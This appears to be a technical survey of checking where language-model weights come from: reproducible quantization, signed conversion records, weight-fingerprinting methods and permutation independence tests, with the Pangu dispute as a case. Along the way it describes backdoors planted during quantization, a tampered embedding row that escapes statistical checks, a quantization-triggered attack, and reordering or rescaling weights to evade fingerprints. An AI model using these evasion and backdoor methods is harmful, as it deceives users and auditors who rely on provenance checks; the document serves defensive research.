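HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories from another account, anthfu. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names and posed as converted versions of other models. Checking for the original developer's signature would not have distinguished them from honest third-party conversions, which also lack it. Quantizing a model changes nearly every stored number, so the developer's manifest contains none of the converted file's hashes.

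The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that whoever converts a model sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, argue that this is not enough, because the new signature identifies the converter but does not show that the file came from the signed parent. A converter who inserted a backdoor during quantization could give the result an equally valid signature.

A publisher can show that a conversion was faithful only if someone else can repeat it and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai investigated whether publishers provide enough information for this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. In each of the remaining 198, they looked for the full-precision weights, any calibration data, the version of the conversion software and details of how it was compiled. None of the repositories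 had all of these.

No GGUF file could pass on its metadata alone, because the format has no standard field for the compiler or processor. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards and found that 19 gave the software version, but none gave the full compilation details. For 148 of the 198, the weights and any calibration data were available or at least traceable through the named base model, and only the record of the software and its build was missing. The result of zero measures what publishers disclose, and a determined verifier may still succeed by guessing the missing details.

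### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories of Qwen models from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. They tried to reproduce two files from each, one in Q4_K_M, a common format with about four bits per weight, and one in Q8_0, which uses about eight. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in one Q4_K_M file, made from Qwen3.5-0.8B, matched exactly.

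| Information used | ARM processor, default build | ARM processor, adjusted build | x86 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and published calibration data | 140 | 260 | 260 |
| The same, plus the format of each tensor | 193 | 335 | 335 |

Two missing details explain the failures. One is the *recipe*, the list of formats for individual tensors. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than that recipe specifies. A verifier can read the actual formats from the converted file's header. Using these formats instead of relying on the format's name, Liu and Tsai went from reproducing none of this model's 23 quantized versions on the x86 machine to reproducing all of them.

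The other detail is a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction*. It lets a processor calculate $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. In two operations, it rounds the product 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01, but in one operation it gets 0.0088.

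Such differences matter because the converter tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny change in the arithmetic can change which one it picks, and therefore the numbers it stores. In a separate test, turning contraction off made the output identical on the two machines for all four formats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default.

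With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on ARM. The one that failed on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors the compiled program to the build machine's processor. None of six configurations reproduced the file, and the best matched 170 of its 339 tensors.

The publisher must also provide the *importance matrix*, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text. The converter uses it to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and model, and all 186 entries differed slightly from the published version. Using the recalculated matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted file.

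If a verifier cannot recreate the publisher's setup, a mismatch could mean tampering or a different compiler. Liu and Tsai tested whether the size of the differences could distinguish the two. Differences from honest conversions were mostly much smaller than those from random changes to the stored numbers, but a cautious threshold still allowed about two million one-step changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights. In a targeted attack, they made small changes to one row of the embedding tensor and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistics did not detect the changes. The attack worked on two of three prompts. Comparing hashes would catch any of these changes, as long as honest conversions always give the same result.

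Repeating only part of the conversion saves little. If an attacker has altered $m$ of a file's $N$ blocks, the chance that a verifier who repeats $k$ random blocks finds at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \geq 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 blocks, the verifier needs to repeat the conversion of about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. That number rises if the attacker alters fewer blocks.

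### Checking the rounding instead

A verifier with the signed parent can sometimes check a conversion without repeating it. Plain rounding with step $s$ moves a weight by at most half a step. If the file stores the weight $w$ as the whole number $q$, the restored weight $qs$ must therefore satisfy

$$|qs - w| \leq \frac{s}{2}$$

In the earlier example, with $s = 0.01$, the restored weight of 0.05 is 0.0037 from its parent, 0.0537, which is within the limit of 0.005. If the converter had stored a 6 instead of a 5, the restored weight would be 0.06, which is 0.0063 away and fails the check. Changing a correctly rounded number by one step puts it at least $s/2$ from the parent, so the change can pass only if the original weight lay exactly halfway between two steps. The verifier can check these distances without knowing which compiler was used.

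The verifier also needs to check the step $s$. A dishonest converter could set $s = 1$, which would round every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, and all of them would pass. In simple formats, the largest weight in a block determines the step, so the verifier can calculate it from the parent, allowing a small margin because the file stores a rounded value. This is harder in formats where the converter searches for the best step, because the verifier has to repeat the search.

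The check fails altogether for methods that compensate for rounding error, such as GPTQ. These methods round some of a layer's weights, then adjust the rest before rounding them, so that the layer's output changes as little as possible.

Suppose two weights are both 0.054 and their inputs are always equal, so that only their sum, 0.108, affects the output. With $s = 0.01$, plain rounding gives 0.05 twice, for a sum of 0.10. A compensating method rounds the first weight to 0.05, adds the lost 0.004 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.058 to 0.06. The sum is now 0.11, closer to the original. But the second restored weight differs from its parent by 0.006, more than $s/2$, so an honest conversion fails the check.

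Loosening the limit would not help, because someone who tampered with a plainly rounded file could produce the same 0.06. The verifier would have to repeat the whole method with the same sample text. Even then, the bytes might not match, since Liu and Tsai warn that methods like GPTQ, which run on graphics processors, may not be exactly repeatable.

### Signed conversion records

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of everything that went into the file, including the parent's hash, the importance matrix's hash, the recipe, the software build, the tokenizer and the chat template. Other people could repeat the conversion from this record and publish signed results in a public log, so ordinary users would only need to look up the outcome.

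The formats for such records already exist. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends the same containers for signed build records that the OMS tools use for manifests. According to Liu and Tsai, SLSA's format can record the importance matrix and the build settings but does not require either, so publishers would need to agree on a stricter version for quantized models.

When a conversion cannot be repeated exactly, special hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which files. The user then has to trust the hardware and the program.

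A faithful conversion can still produce a harmful file. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 attack that prepares a full-precision model to misbehave only after quantization. The developer signs the model, an honest converter quantizes it, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same harmful file. Liu and Tsai briefly tried to run the attack on a small model but did not succeed.

### Proof of training

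The same idea could in principle extend back to training. The trainer would save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the training data and settings, and a verifier would rerun some of the stretches between them. This would require a lot of storage. A thousand checkpoints of a model with seven billion weights would take 14 terabytes, plus the data needed to resume training. Rerunning ten of a thousand stretches would take about 1% of the original computation, but it would have only a 1% chance of catching a single faked stretch.

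Different hardware can also produce slightly different weights from the same training step, so the verifier has to allow a margin, and a forger can try to stay within it. Cryptographic proofs can let the verifier skip the rerun, but producing them takes the trainer far more computation than the training itself. Both approaches need the trainer's cooperation from the start, so they cannot establish the history of an unlabelled model whose maker kept no such records.

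## Comparing weights that have been changed

Someone who has neither a signature nor training records can still compare a model's weights with those of known models. File hashes stop matching once fine-tuning or quantization changes the stored bits, but the weights' values usually stay close to the originals.

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. If a second developer uses the same architecture and even the same data but different starting weights, the two sets of finished weights will not resemble each other position by position. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the result stays close to its parent and far from every independently trained model.

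### Cosine similarity

To measure how near, write the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the same order. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and $\|a\|$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of squares. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

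Suppose fine-tuning adds a change $d$ whose norm is 5% of the norm of $a$. With so many dimensions, a change that has nothing to do with $a$ is almost exactly perpendicular to it, so $a \cdot d \approx 0$ and

$$\cos(a, a+d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.9988$$

Two independent random lists of $n$ numbers centred on zero have a cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. The modelDNA tool reads a sample of 524,288 numbers from each large tensor, and for random lists of that length the cosine is about 0.0014 in size.

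Real models behave much like this. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine of 0.998 between a 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B and its full-precision parent. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, the cosine was 0.003. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a change whose norm is about 6% of the original weights' norm.

Light fine-tuning changes the weights about as much as 4-bit quantization does. Vicuna-7B is a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on 370 million tokens. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) reports a cosine of 0.9986 between the two models' weights, which corresponds to a 5% change. The cosine therefore identifies the parent but cannot distinguish a lightly fine-tuned model from a 4-bit copy. modelDNA labels heavily quantized copies as fine-tunes, with a note that they may only be quantized.

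Heavier training moves the weights much further. CodeLlama-7B is Llama-2-7B trained on another 500 billion tokens, and its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original weights. A change perpendicular to the original weights would have to be 1.6 times as large as they are to lower the similarity that much. The similarity is still well above the average of 0.034 that Tang and colleagues found across 588 pairs of unrelated models.

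That average is far above what random lists give, probably because some tensors, such as the scale factors in normalization layers, hold mostly positive numbers in every model. A sensible threshold therefore has to be based on comparisons between real unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.5, Tang and colleagues had no false matches and found 91.7% of 84 related pairs.

### Reordering the hidden units

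The cosine is useful only if both lists are in the same order, and an attacker can change the order without affecting what the model does. The feed-forward part of a layer takes an input $x$, calculates a value for each of several thousand hidden units, and combines these values into an output:

$$F(x) = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

The function $\phi$ acts on each hidden value separately. Each hidden unit has one column in $W_1$, one number in $b_1$ and one row in $W_2$. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns of any matrix it multiplies from the right. The attacker replaces $W_1$ with $W_1P$, $b_1$ with $b_1P$, and $W_2$ with $P^{-1}W_2$. Since $\phi$ treats every unit alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it:

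$$\phi(xW_1P + b_1P)P^{-1}W_2 + b_2 = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)PP^{-1}W_2 + b_2 = F(x)$$

For example, a layer might have one input, two hidden units and no biases, with a $\phi$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the first weights are (4, 1) and the second are (2, 5), an input of 1 gives $4 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 = 13$. Swapping the units changes the weights to (1, 4) and (5, 2). The output is still 13, but the cosine between the old and new first weights is only 0.47.

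The attacker can similarly reorder the attention matrices and the hidden dimension, which is the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Tang and colleagues compared two models with reordered copies of themselves. Reordering only the feed-forward units reduced the cosine similarity to 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reordering everything reduced it to 0.09 and 0.04. Reordering requires no training data or further training.

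An investigator can respond by comparing quantities that reordering does not affect, or by working out the new order and undoing it.

### Products that cancel the reordering

HuRef, published in 2024, takes the first approach. The attention part of a layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which parts of the text the model relates to each other, and the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what information it passes on. HuRef multiplies matrices in pairs, with the embeddings of some chosen tokens on either side:

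$$M_a = E\,W_QW_K^{\top}E^{\top}, \qquad M_b = E\,W_VW_O\,E^{\top}, \qquad M_f = E\,W_1W_2\,E^{\top}$$

Each row of $E$ is the embedding of one token. If an attacker reorders the feed-forward units, the product $W_1W_2$ becomes $W_1PP^{-1}W_2$, which is the same matrix. Reordering the hidden dimension with a permutation $R$ turns $E$ into $ER$, $W_1$ into $R^{\top}W_1$ and $W_2$ into $W_2R$. Because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, $M_f$ is again unchanged:

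$$(ER)(R^{\top}W_1)(W_2R)(R^{\top}E^{\top}) = E\,W_1W_2\,E^{\top}$$

The same cancellation works for the attention products. The investigator then calculates the cosine between the two models' products.

HuRef's score stayed at 1.0000 when Tang and colleagues reordered the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the fingerprint from 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers. It consists of six matrix products, each 4,096 by 4,096, and takes up 384 mebibytes regardless of the model's size.

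HuRef works less well after long training. Llemma-7B is a mathematics model derived from Llama-2-7B with 700 billion tokens of further training. Its plain cosine with the parent was 0.51, but its HuRef score was only 0.016. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reuses an earlier measurement of 0.23 for the same pair, so the result also depends on the implementation. The scores are probably low because each product has four factors, and the changes in them compound. If every factor had a cosine of 0.51 with its original, the product's cosine would be roughly $0.51^4 \approx 0.07$.

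The choice of tokens can also inflate a HuRef score. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would make Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 rounds of keeping and recombining the best candidates, they raised the similarity of the models' HuRef feature vectors from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A HuRef score is therefore poor evidence if the accuser was free to choose the tokens.

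### Singular values and eigenvalues

GhostSpec and SELF avoid this by leaving out the embeddings. Without them, reordering the hidden dimension does change the product $X = W_QW_K^{\top}$, which becomes $R^{\top}XR$. But its singular values stay the same. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

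stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other as it is, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping its rows changes where the stretched directions point but not how much they stretch.

Small changes to the weights also have a limited effect. A change $\Delta$ to a matrix cannot move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta$:

$$|\sigma_i(X + \Delta) - \sigma_i(X)| \leq \|\Delta\|_2$$

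*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, which calculates the singular values of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ and $W_VW_O$ in every layer. It keeps the largest ones and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It then computes a score from the mean squared difference between two models' lists, and a score near 1 means the models are similar. The paper cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly affected the directions with small singular values.

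Wang, Ma and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models that involved Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. Llemma scored 0.95 against Llama-2-7B despite 700 billion tokens of further training. A copy with 70% of its weights pruned and some retraining scored 0.97, and a merge that included Llama-2-7B scored 0.98. Over all pairs, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are true, with recall, the share of true matches that are reported. But they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on these same pairs, so the score is likely to be lower on new ones.

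SELF adds the eigenvalues of a second product, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a square matrix scales the directions it does not turn. They protect against an attacker who multiplies $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $C$ and $W_K$ by $C^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse. This leaves the attention scores unchanged in some older models and turns the second product into

$$(W_QC)^{\top}(W_KC^{-\top}) = C^{\top}(W_Q^{\top}W_K)C^{-\top}$$

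which has the same eigenvalues as before. Most current models rotate the queries and keys according to their position in the text, which leaves the attacker fewer choices of $C$.

Zhang and colleagues take the 256 largest singular values and 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers and scale each list to a norm of 1. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these scaled values, and they treat models less than 24 apart as related. In their first test, which included derivatives of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the derivative furthest from its parent was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at 20.98, and the unrelated models were more than 34 away. Quantizing Llama-2-7B to 4 bits moved it by only 0.0156.

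Structured pruning came closest to defeating SELF. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B is Llama-2-7B pruned to less than a fifth of its size and then retrained. Its distance from Llama-2-7B was 23.25 before the retraining, barely under the threshold, and 16.81 afterwards.

On LeafBench, a test set of 65 models derived from seven base models, SELF detected 97.9% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.8% for HuRef. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on LeafBench, so their reported accuracy of 99.6% is probably somewhat optimistic.

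They also tried to evade their own method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to push its fingerprint away from the original's. The model's predictions deteriorated badly while the distance was still below 17. Wang, Ma and colleagues similarly found it difficult to change the singular values of a small Llama model without harming its performance. A more careful attack might still succeed, but simply reordering or rescaling the weights is no longer enough to evade detection.

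Neither method requires running the model. For Llama-2-7B, GhostSpec analyses 64 matrix products, each 4,096 by 4,096, and SELF analyses 16. Finding the singular values or eigenvalues of one such matrix takes a few hundred billion arithmetic operations, or several seconds on an ordinary processor, so the whole comparison should take minutes. SELF uses only the query and key matrices from eight layers, which make up about half a gigabyte of the 13-gigabyte model.

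Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches space but not in which directions, so two unrelated models can look fairly similar. For example, GhostSpec gave Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B a similarity score of 0.50.

### Putting the units back in order

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, take the second approach and try to undo the reordering. Some of them had also worked on HuRef. They first show that, in models with the usual type of normalization, an attacker can reorder the hidden dimension, flip the signs of some of its entries and multiply everything by a constant. Most other changes to the embeddings would alter the model's output. AWM recovers the order and signs in three steps:

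1. It takes the embeddings of all tokens that the two vocabularies share.
2. It calculates the cosine between every embedding column in one model and every column in the other.
3. It finds the one-to-one pairing of columns with the largest total cosine, ignoring signs. The sign of each matched cosine then shows whether the attacker flipped that column.

The third step is a linear assignment problem, the same as assigning workers to jobs to maximize the total benefit. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, solves it exactly.

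AWM applies the recovered order and signs to the query and key matrices and compares them layer by layer. An attacker may also have rotated these matrices, so AWM does not compare their entries directly. It uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the relationships among a matrix's rows. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two matrices, with $n$ matching rows each, it first calculates $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. These tables contain the product of every row with every other row. Rotating $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $U$ does not affect its table, because $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The similarity is then

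$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the averages from the table, and tr sums the diagonal. CKA in this form is the cosine similarity between the two tables after that subtraction.

The basic CKA formula can give unrelated matrices a high score. The diagonal of each table contains every row's product with itself, which is always positive, so any two tables are similar there. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated random matrices, each with 200 rows of 8,192 numbers, and got a CKA of 0.976. For random matrices with $n$ rows of $d$ numbers, the expected value is about $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated square matrices would score about 0.5. AWM uses a corrected version that sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for the averages, which gave a score of 0.001 on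 the same random matrices.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones. The unrelated pairs scored below 0.5% on average and 1.5% at most, and every related pair scored above 1.5%. The hardest case of long training was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. Zeng and colleagues report that its score was 135 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, which works out to about 38%. HuRef scored the same pair within one standard deviation of its own average for unrelated pairs, so it could not identify the parent.

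AWM came closest to missing a one-billion-weight model pruned from Llama-3-8B, which scored about 4%. This is above every unrelated pair, but by a much narrower margin than the perfect overall result suggests. AWM had no false positives among 90 pairs, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, or higher, since the pairs came from only 20 models.

The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090, a graphics card for home computers.

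### The methods on the same models

The table compares several models with Llama-2-7B using each method. Four of the methods report similarities, where higher means closer, but SELF reports a distance, so lower means closer. The approximate AWM figures come from converting Zeng and colleagues' standard deviations back into percentages.

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Plain cosine | HuRef | GhostSpec | SELF distance | AWM |
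|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (370 million more tokens) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 99.95% |
| Llemma-7B (700 billion more tokens) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 12.7 | about 71% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (pruned, then retrained) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 16.8 | about 84% |
| An unrelated model | 0.00 (OPT-6.7B) | 0.12 (MPT-7B) | 0.50 (OPT-6.7B) | 34.5 (Mistral-7B) | 0.8% (LLaMA-7B) |

The gap between a method's scores for related and unrelated models matters more than how high it scores a derivative. GhostSpec gives the derivative Llemma 0.95 and AWM gives it only 71%, but AWM's scores for unrelated models are all close to zero, while one of GhostSpec's reaches 0.50.

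EvoLLM-JP-7B is a merge of three models. Its similarity to each of them is about 0.999 by both HuRef and plain cosine, and its SELF distances from them are 2.11, 2.15 and 2.19. But all three parents are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so a plain fine-tune of Mistral-7B might also be close to all of them. The scores are enough to identify the family, but not to show that someone merged these particular models.

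Weight comparisons can also miss a model that contributed little to a merge. On LeafBench, both SELF and HuRef failed to link the merged model dot-v2.7 to TinyLlama, which had supplied only a small share of its weights. Zeng and colleagues did not test AWM on merged models.

### The Pangu dispute

The best-known accusation based on weights used a simpler measure than any of these. In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI community argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Later papers cite the paper under six authors' names, but Bin Adil and Aamir describe the group as anonymous.

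The method reduces each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. Plotting this number for every layer gives a curve. If $s_l$ and $t_l$ are the values for layer $l$ in the two models, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ are their averages, the correlation between the curves is

$$r = \frac{\sum_l (s_l - \bar{s})(t_l - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_l (s_l - \bar{s})^2 \sum_l (t_l - \bar{t})^2}}$$

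The correlation depends on the shapes of the curves, not their overall height or scale. The curve survives a good deal of further training, and reordering a matrix does not affect it because the entries stay the same. But rescaling can affect it. An attacker could halve the query matrix and double the key matrix in selected layers, which would change both curves without changing the model's output.

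The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was the 0.927 that started the dispute, and Huawei denied any derivation. Unrelated pairs of models had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, probably because the early, middle and late layers of language models tend to differ in similar ways. If the 48 points on each curve, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B, were independent random numbers, unrelated models would typically correlate at about 0.15 in either direction, and 0.927 would be practically impossible by chance. Given the measured range, the relevant comparison is with 0.7 rather than zero, which makes the gap much smaller.

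According to the Honest AGI analysis, pairs of models with a known common origin scored above 0.9, which put Pangu and Qwen in the related range. How much this proves depends on which unrelated models were in the comparison group. The most informative ones would have the same number of layers as Qwen2.5-14B, a similar design and similar training settings, because any of these might produce similar curves without copying. A group of very different models would make almost any two models with similar designs look suspicious. The group also has to be large, because if it contained 20 pairs and none exceeded 0.7, the true share of unrelated pairs above 0.7 could still be more than 10%.

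Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the score for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated pairs. Their tool therefore prints that range next to every score. The range makes a score easier to interpret, but it does not provide an exact p-value, which requires a formal statistical test.

Wang, Ma and colleagues later examined the same dispute with GhostSpec. Pangu scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B. It scored 0.35 with Yi-1.5-9B and 0.00 with Llama-2-13B. These results are consistent with the original analysis, although GhostSpec uses a different property of the weights.

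In the same set of comparisons, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, although they come from different companies and have no known connection. Qwen2.5-14B and its derivative Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored only a little higher, at 0.87. The eight models form just 28 pairs, so one surprisingly high score among them is a reason for caution about the score of 0.93. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the connection between Pangu and Qwen "potential" and say that it needs further evidence.

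The two analyses together make shared ancestry a serious possibility, but they are not fully independent because both rely on the attention matrices of the same models. Huawei's checkpoints from early in training would be much stronger evidence than another similarity score. If Huawei's model started from random weights, its earliest checkpoints should not resemble Qwen.

### Changed layers and vocabularies

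Comparing models layer by layer becomes harder when one of them has gained or lost layers. SOLAR-10.7B's developers created it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports no match for it and flags the difference in layer counts. The tool does not identify which layers correspond, so this result is not evidence that the models are independent.

GhostSpec does try. It calculates the distance $D_{ij}$ between every layer $i$ of the shorter model and every layer $j$ of the longer one, then looks for the cheapest way to pair them in order. It adds a penalty $\rho$ for each layer it skips:

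$$C_{ij} = D_{ij} + \min_{k<j}\left[C_{i-1,k} + (j-k-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the lowest total cost of pairing the first $i$ layers when layer $i$ is paired with layer $j$. An 11-billion-weight model expanded from Mistral-7B scored 0.98 with this method. AWM solves another assignment problem to pair the layers. SELF compares only the first eight, so adding or removing layers after those does not affect it. Searching for the best pairing can also make unrelated models look more alike, so the unrelated models in the comparison group need the same search.

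Adding tokens to a model's vocabulary causes a different problem, because it adds rows to the embedding tensor. If a program joins all the tensors into one long list before calculating the cosine, the extra rows shift every later weight out of position. This may explain why the reported cosines for WizardMath-7B, a light fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, differ so much. Tang and colleagues, who matched corresponding tensors first, measured 0.9996, while Zhang and colleagues reuse an earlier figure of 0.0250.

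Adding a few tokens to the vocabulary is harmless if the program matches the tensors and rows correctly. But AWM and HuRef may miss a real derivative if a developer replaces almost the whole vocabulary and trains new embeddings for it. AWM needs shared tokens to recover the order of the hidden dimension, and HuRef needs embeddings of the same tokens in both models. GhostSpec and SELF do not use the embeddings, so they are better choices in that case.

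### Distilled models

Comparing weights cannot link a student to its teacher if the student started from its own random weights, but many students start from an existing model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, and got 3.37, far below their threshold of 24. SELF detected the Qwen weights here, though they present the result as a successful test on a distilled model. Evidence of the link to DeepSeek-R1 would have to come from the model's documentation or its behaviour.

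## Statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently

As in the Pangu dispute, how to interpret a similarity score depends on which unrelated models it is compared with. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making the comparison group from one of the two models being tested. The test randomly reorders that model's hidden units many times, then checks whether the original resembles the second model more than the reordered copies do. This gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were trained independently.

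### What a low p-value rejects

The null hypothesis, which is the claim the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent:

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are all the weights of the two models. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random and count everything else, including the training data and its order, as a fixed part of the training procedure. Two models that started from separate random weights therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

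A low p-value shows that the models share an origin but not which came first. The p-value would be low if the first model were a fine-tune of the second, if the second were a fine-tune of the first, or if both came from a third. Determining the order requires release dates or training records.

Two models are also dependent if they started from identical weights. Two developers who ran the same initialization code with the same random seed, the number that sets the random number generator, would start from the same weights without copying anything. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a related method and explicitly counts such models as related. A shared seed is most plausible as an explanation when one developer trained both models with the same code.

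### The permutation test

The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity $\phi$, such as the distance between the two models' weights with a minus sign in front, so that higher means more alike.
2. Calculate $\phi_0 = \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for the real pair.
3. Make $T$ copies of the first model, each with its hidden units in a new random order, which leaves the outputs unchanged.
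4. Calculate the similarity $\phi_t$ between each copy and the second model.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the original, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi_t \geq \phi_0\}}{T+1}$$

This formula counts ties against the original, which can only make $p$ too large. Zhu and colleagues break ties at random instead, which makes $p$ exact. Their printed pseudocode can return 0, but their theorem and results both have a minimum of $1/(T+1)$.

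The comparison is fair because the first model could just as easily have had its units in any other order. Let $\theta^0$ be its starting weights, $A$ the training procedure and $\pi$ a reordering. Initialization draws every unit's weights in the same way, so $\pi(\theta^0)$ was as likely a starting point as $\theta^0$. Training also treats every unit alike, so reordering the units before training has the same effect as reordering them afterwards:

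$$\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0))$$

The same training could therefore have produced each reordered copy with the same probability as the original. If the second model is independent of the first, nothing in it favours the original order, so the original is equally likely to take any rank among the $T+1$ versions. This gives the theorem that, under the null hypothesis, $p$ is equally likely to be any of $1/(T+1), 2/(T+1), \ldots, 1$. With 99 copies, the chance of getting 0.01 is exactly 1%.

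A fine-tune of the first model keeps its parent's units in order, so the original stands out from copies with reordered units. It does not stand out when the second model is a student trained on the first model's outputs, because reordering the units does not change those outputs and the student cannot learn the order from them.

Common training algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, treat all units alike, although a procedure that gave each unit a different learning rate based on its position would not. The argument also fails for dropout, which switches off random units during training, if one treats the choice of units as fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to cover dropout when the choice is random.

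These assumptions apply only to the first model. A developer who knows how they trained their own model can test anyone else's without trusting its maker, and the false positive rate will still be correct. But someone who fine-tunes the developer's model and then shuffles its units will probably escape detection.

### A toy example with five units

Suppose each hidden unit has two incoming weights, so we can draw it as an arrow. The table gives the direction of each arrow in three small models. The cosine similarity of two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

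| Unit | Model A | B, a fine-tune of A | C, trained independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 15° | 160° |
| 2 | 80° | 75° | 290° |
| 3 | 150° | 155° | 20° |
| 4 | 220° | 215° | 230° |
| 5 | 300° | 310° | 70° |

If similarity is measured as the total cosine between units in the same position, A and B score 4.97 out of a possible 5. Five units have 120 possible orders, and each of the other 119 orders of A would score lower against B, so the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

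A and C score −2.03. Every unit in C has a close counterpart somewhere in A, so one reordering of A's units would raise the score to 4.92, almost as high as the score for A and B. Models that learn from similar data may well develop similar units, but similar units in the same positions indicate a derivative.

### Getting small p-values cheaply

With $T$ copies, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(T+1)$. To report a p-value of one in a million, a tester would need to make 999,999 copies and compare billions of weights for each.

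Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the units directly. They calculate the cosine between every unit in one model and every unit in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, as AWM does for embedding columns. If the models are independent, the symmetry argument makes every pairing equally likely. If one derives from the other, unit 1 should mostly pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to this:

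$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference between a unit's position and the position of its partner.

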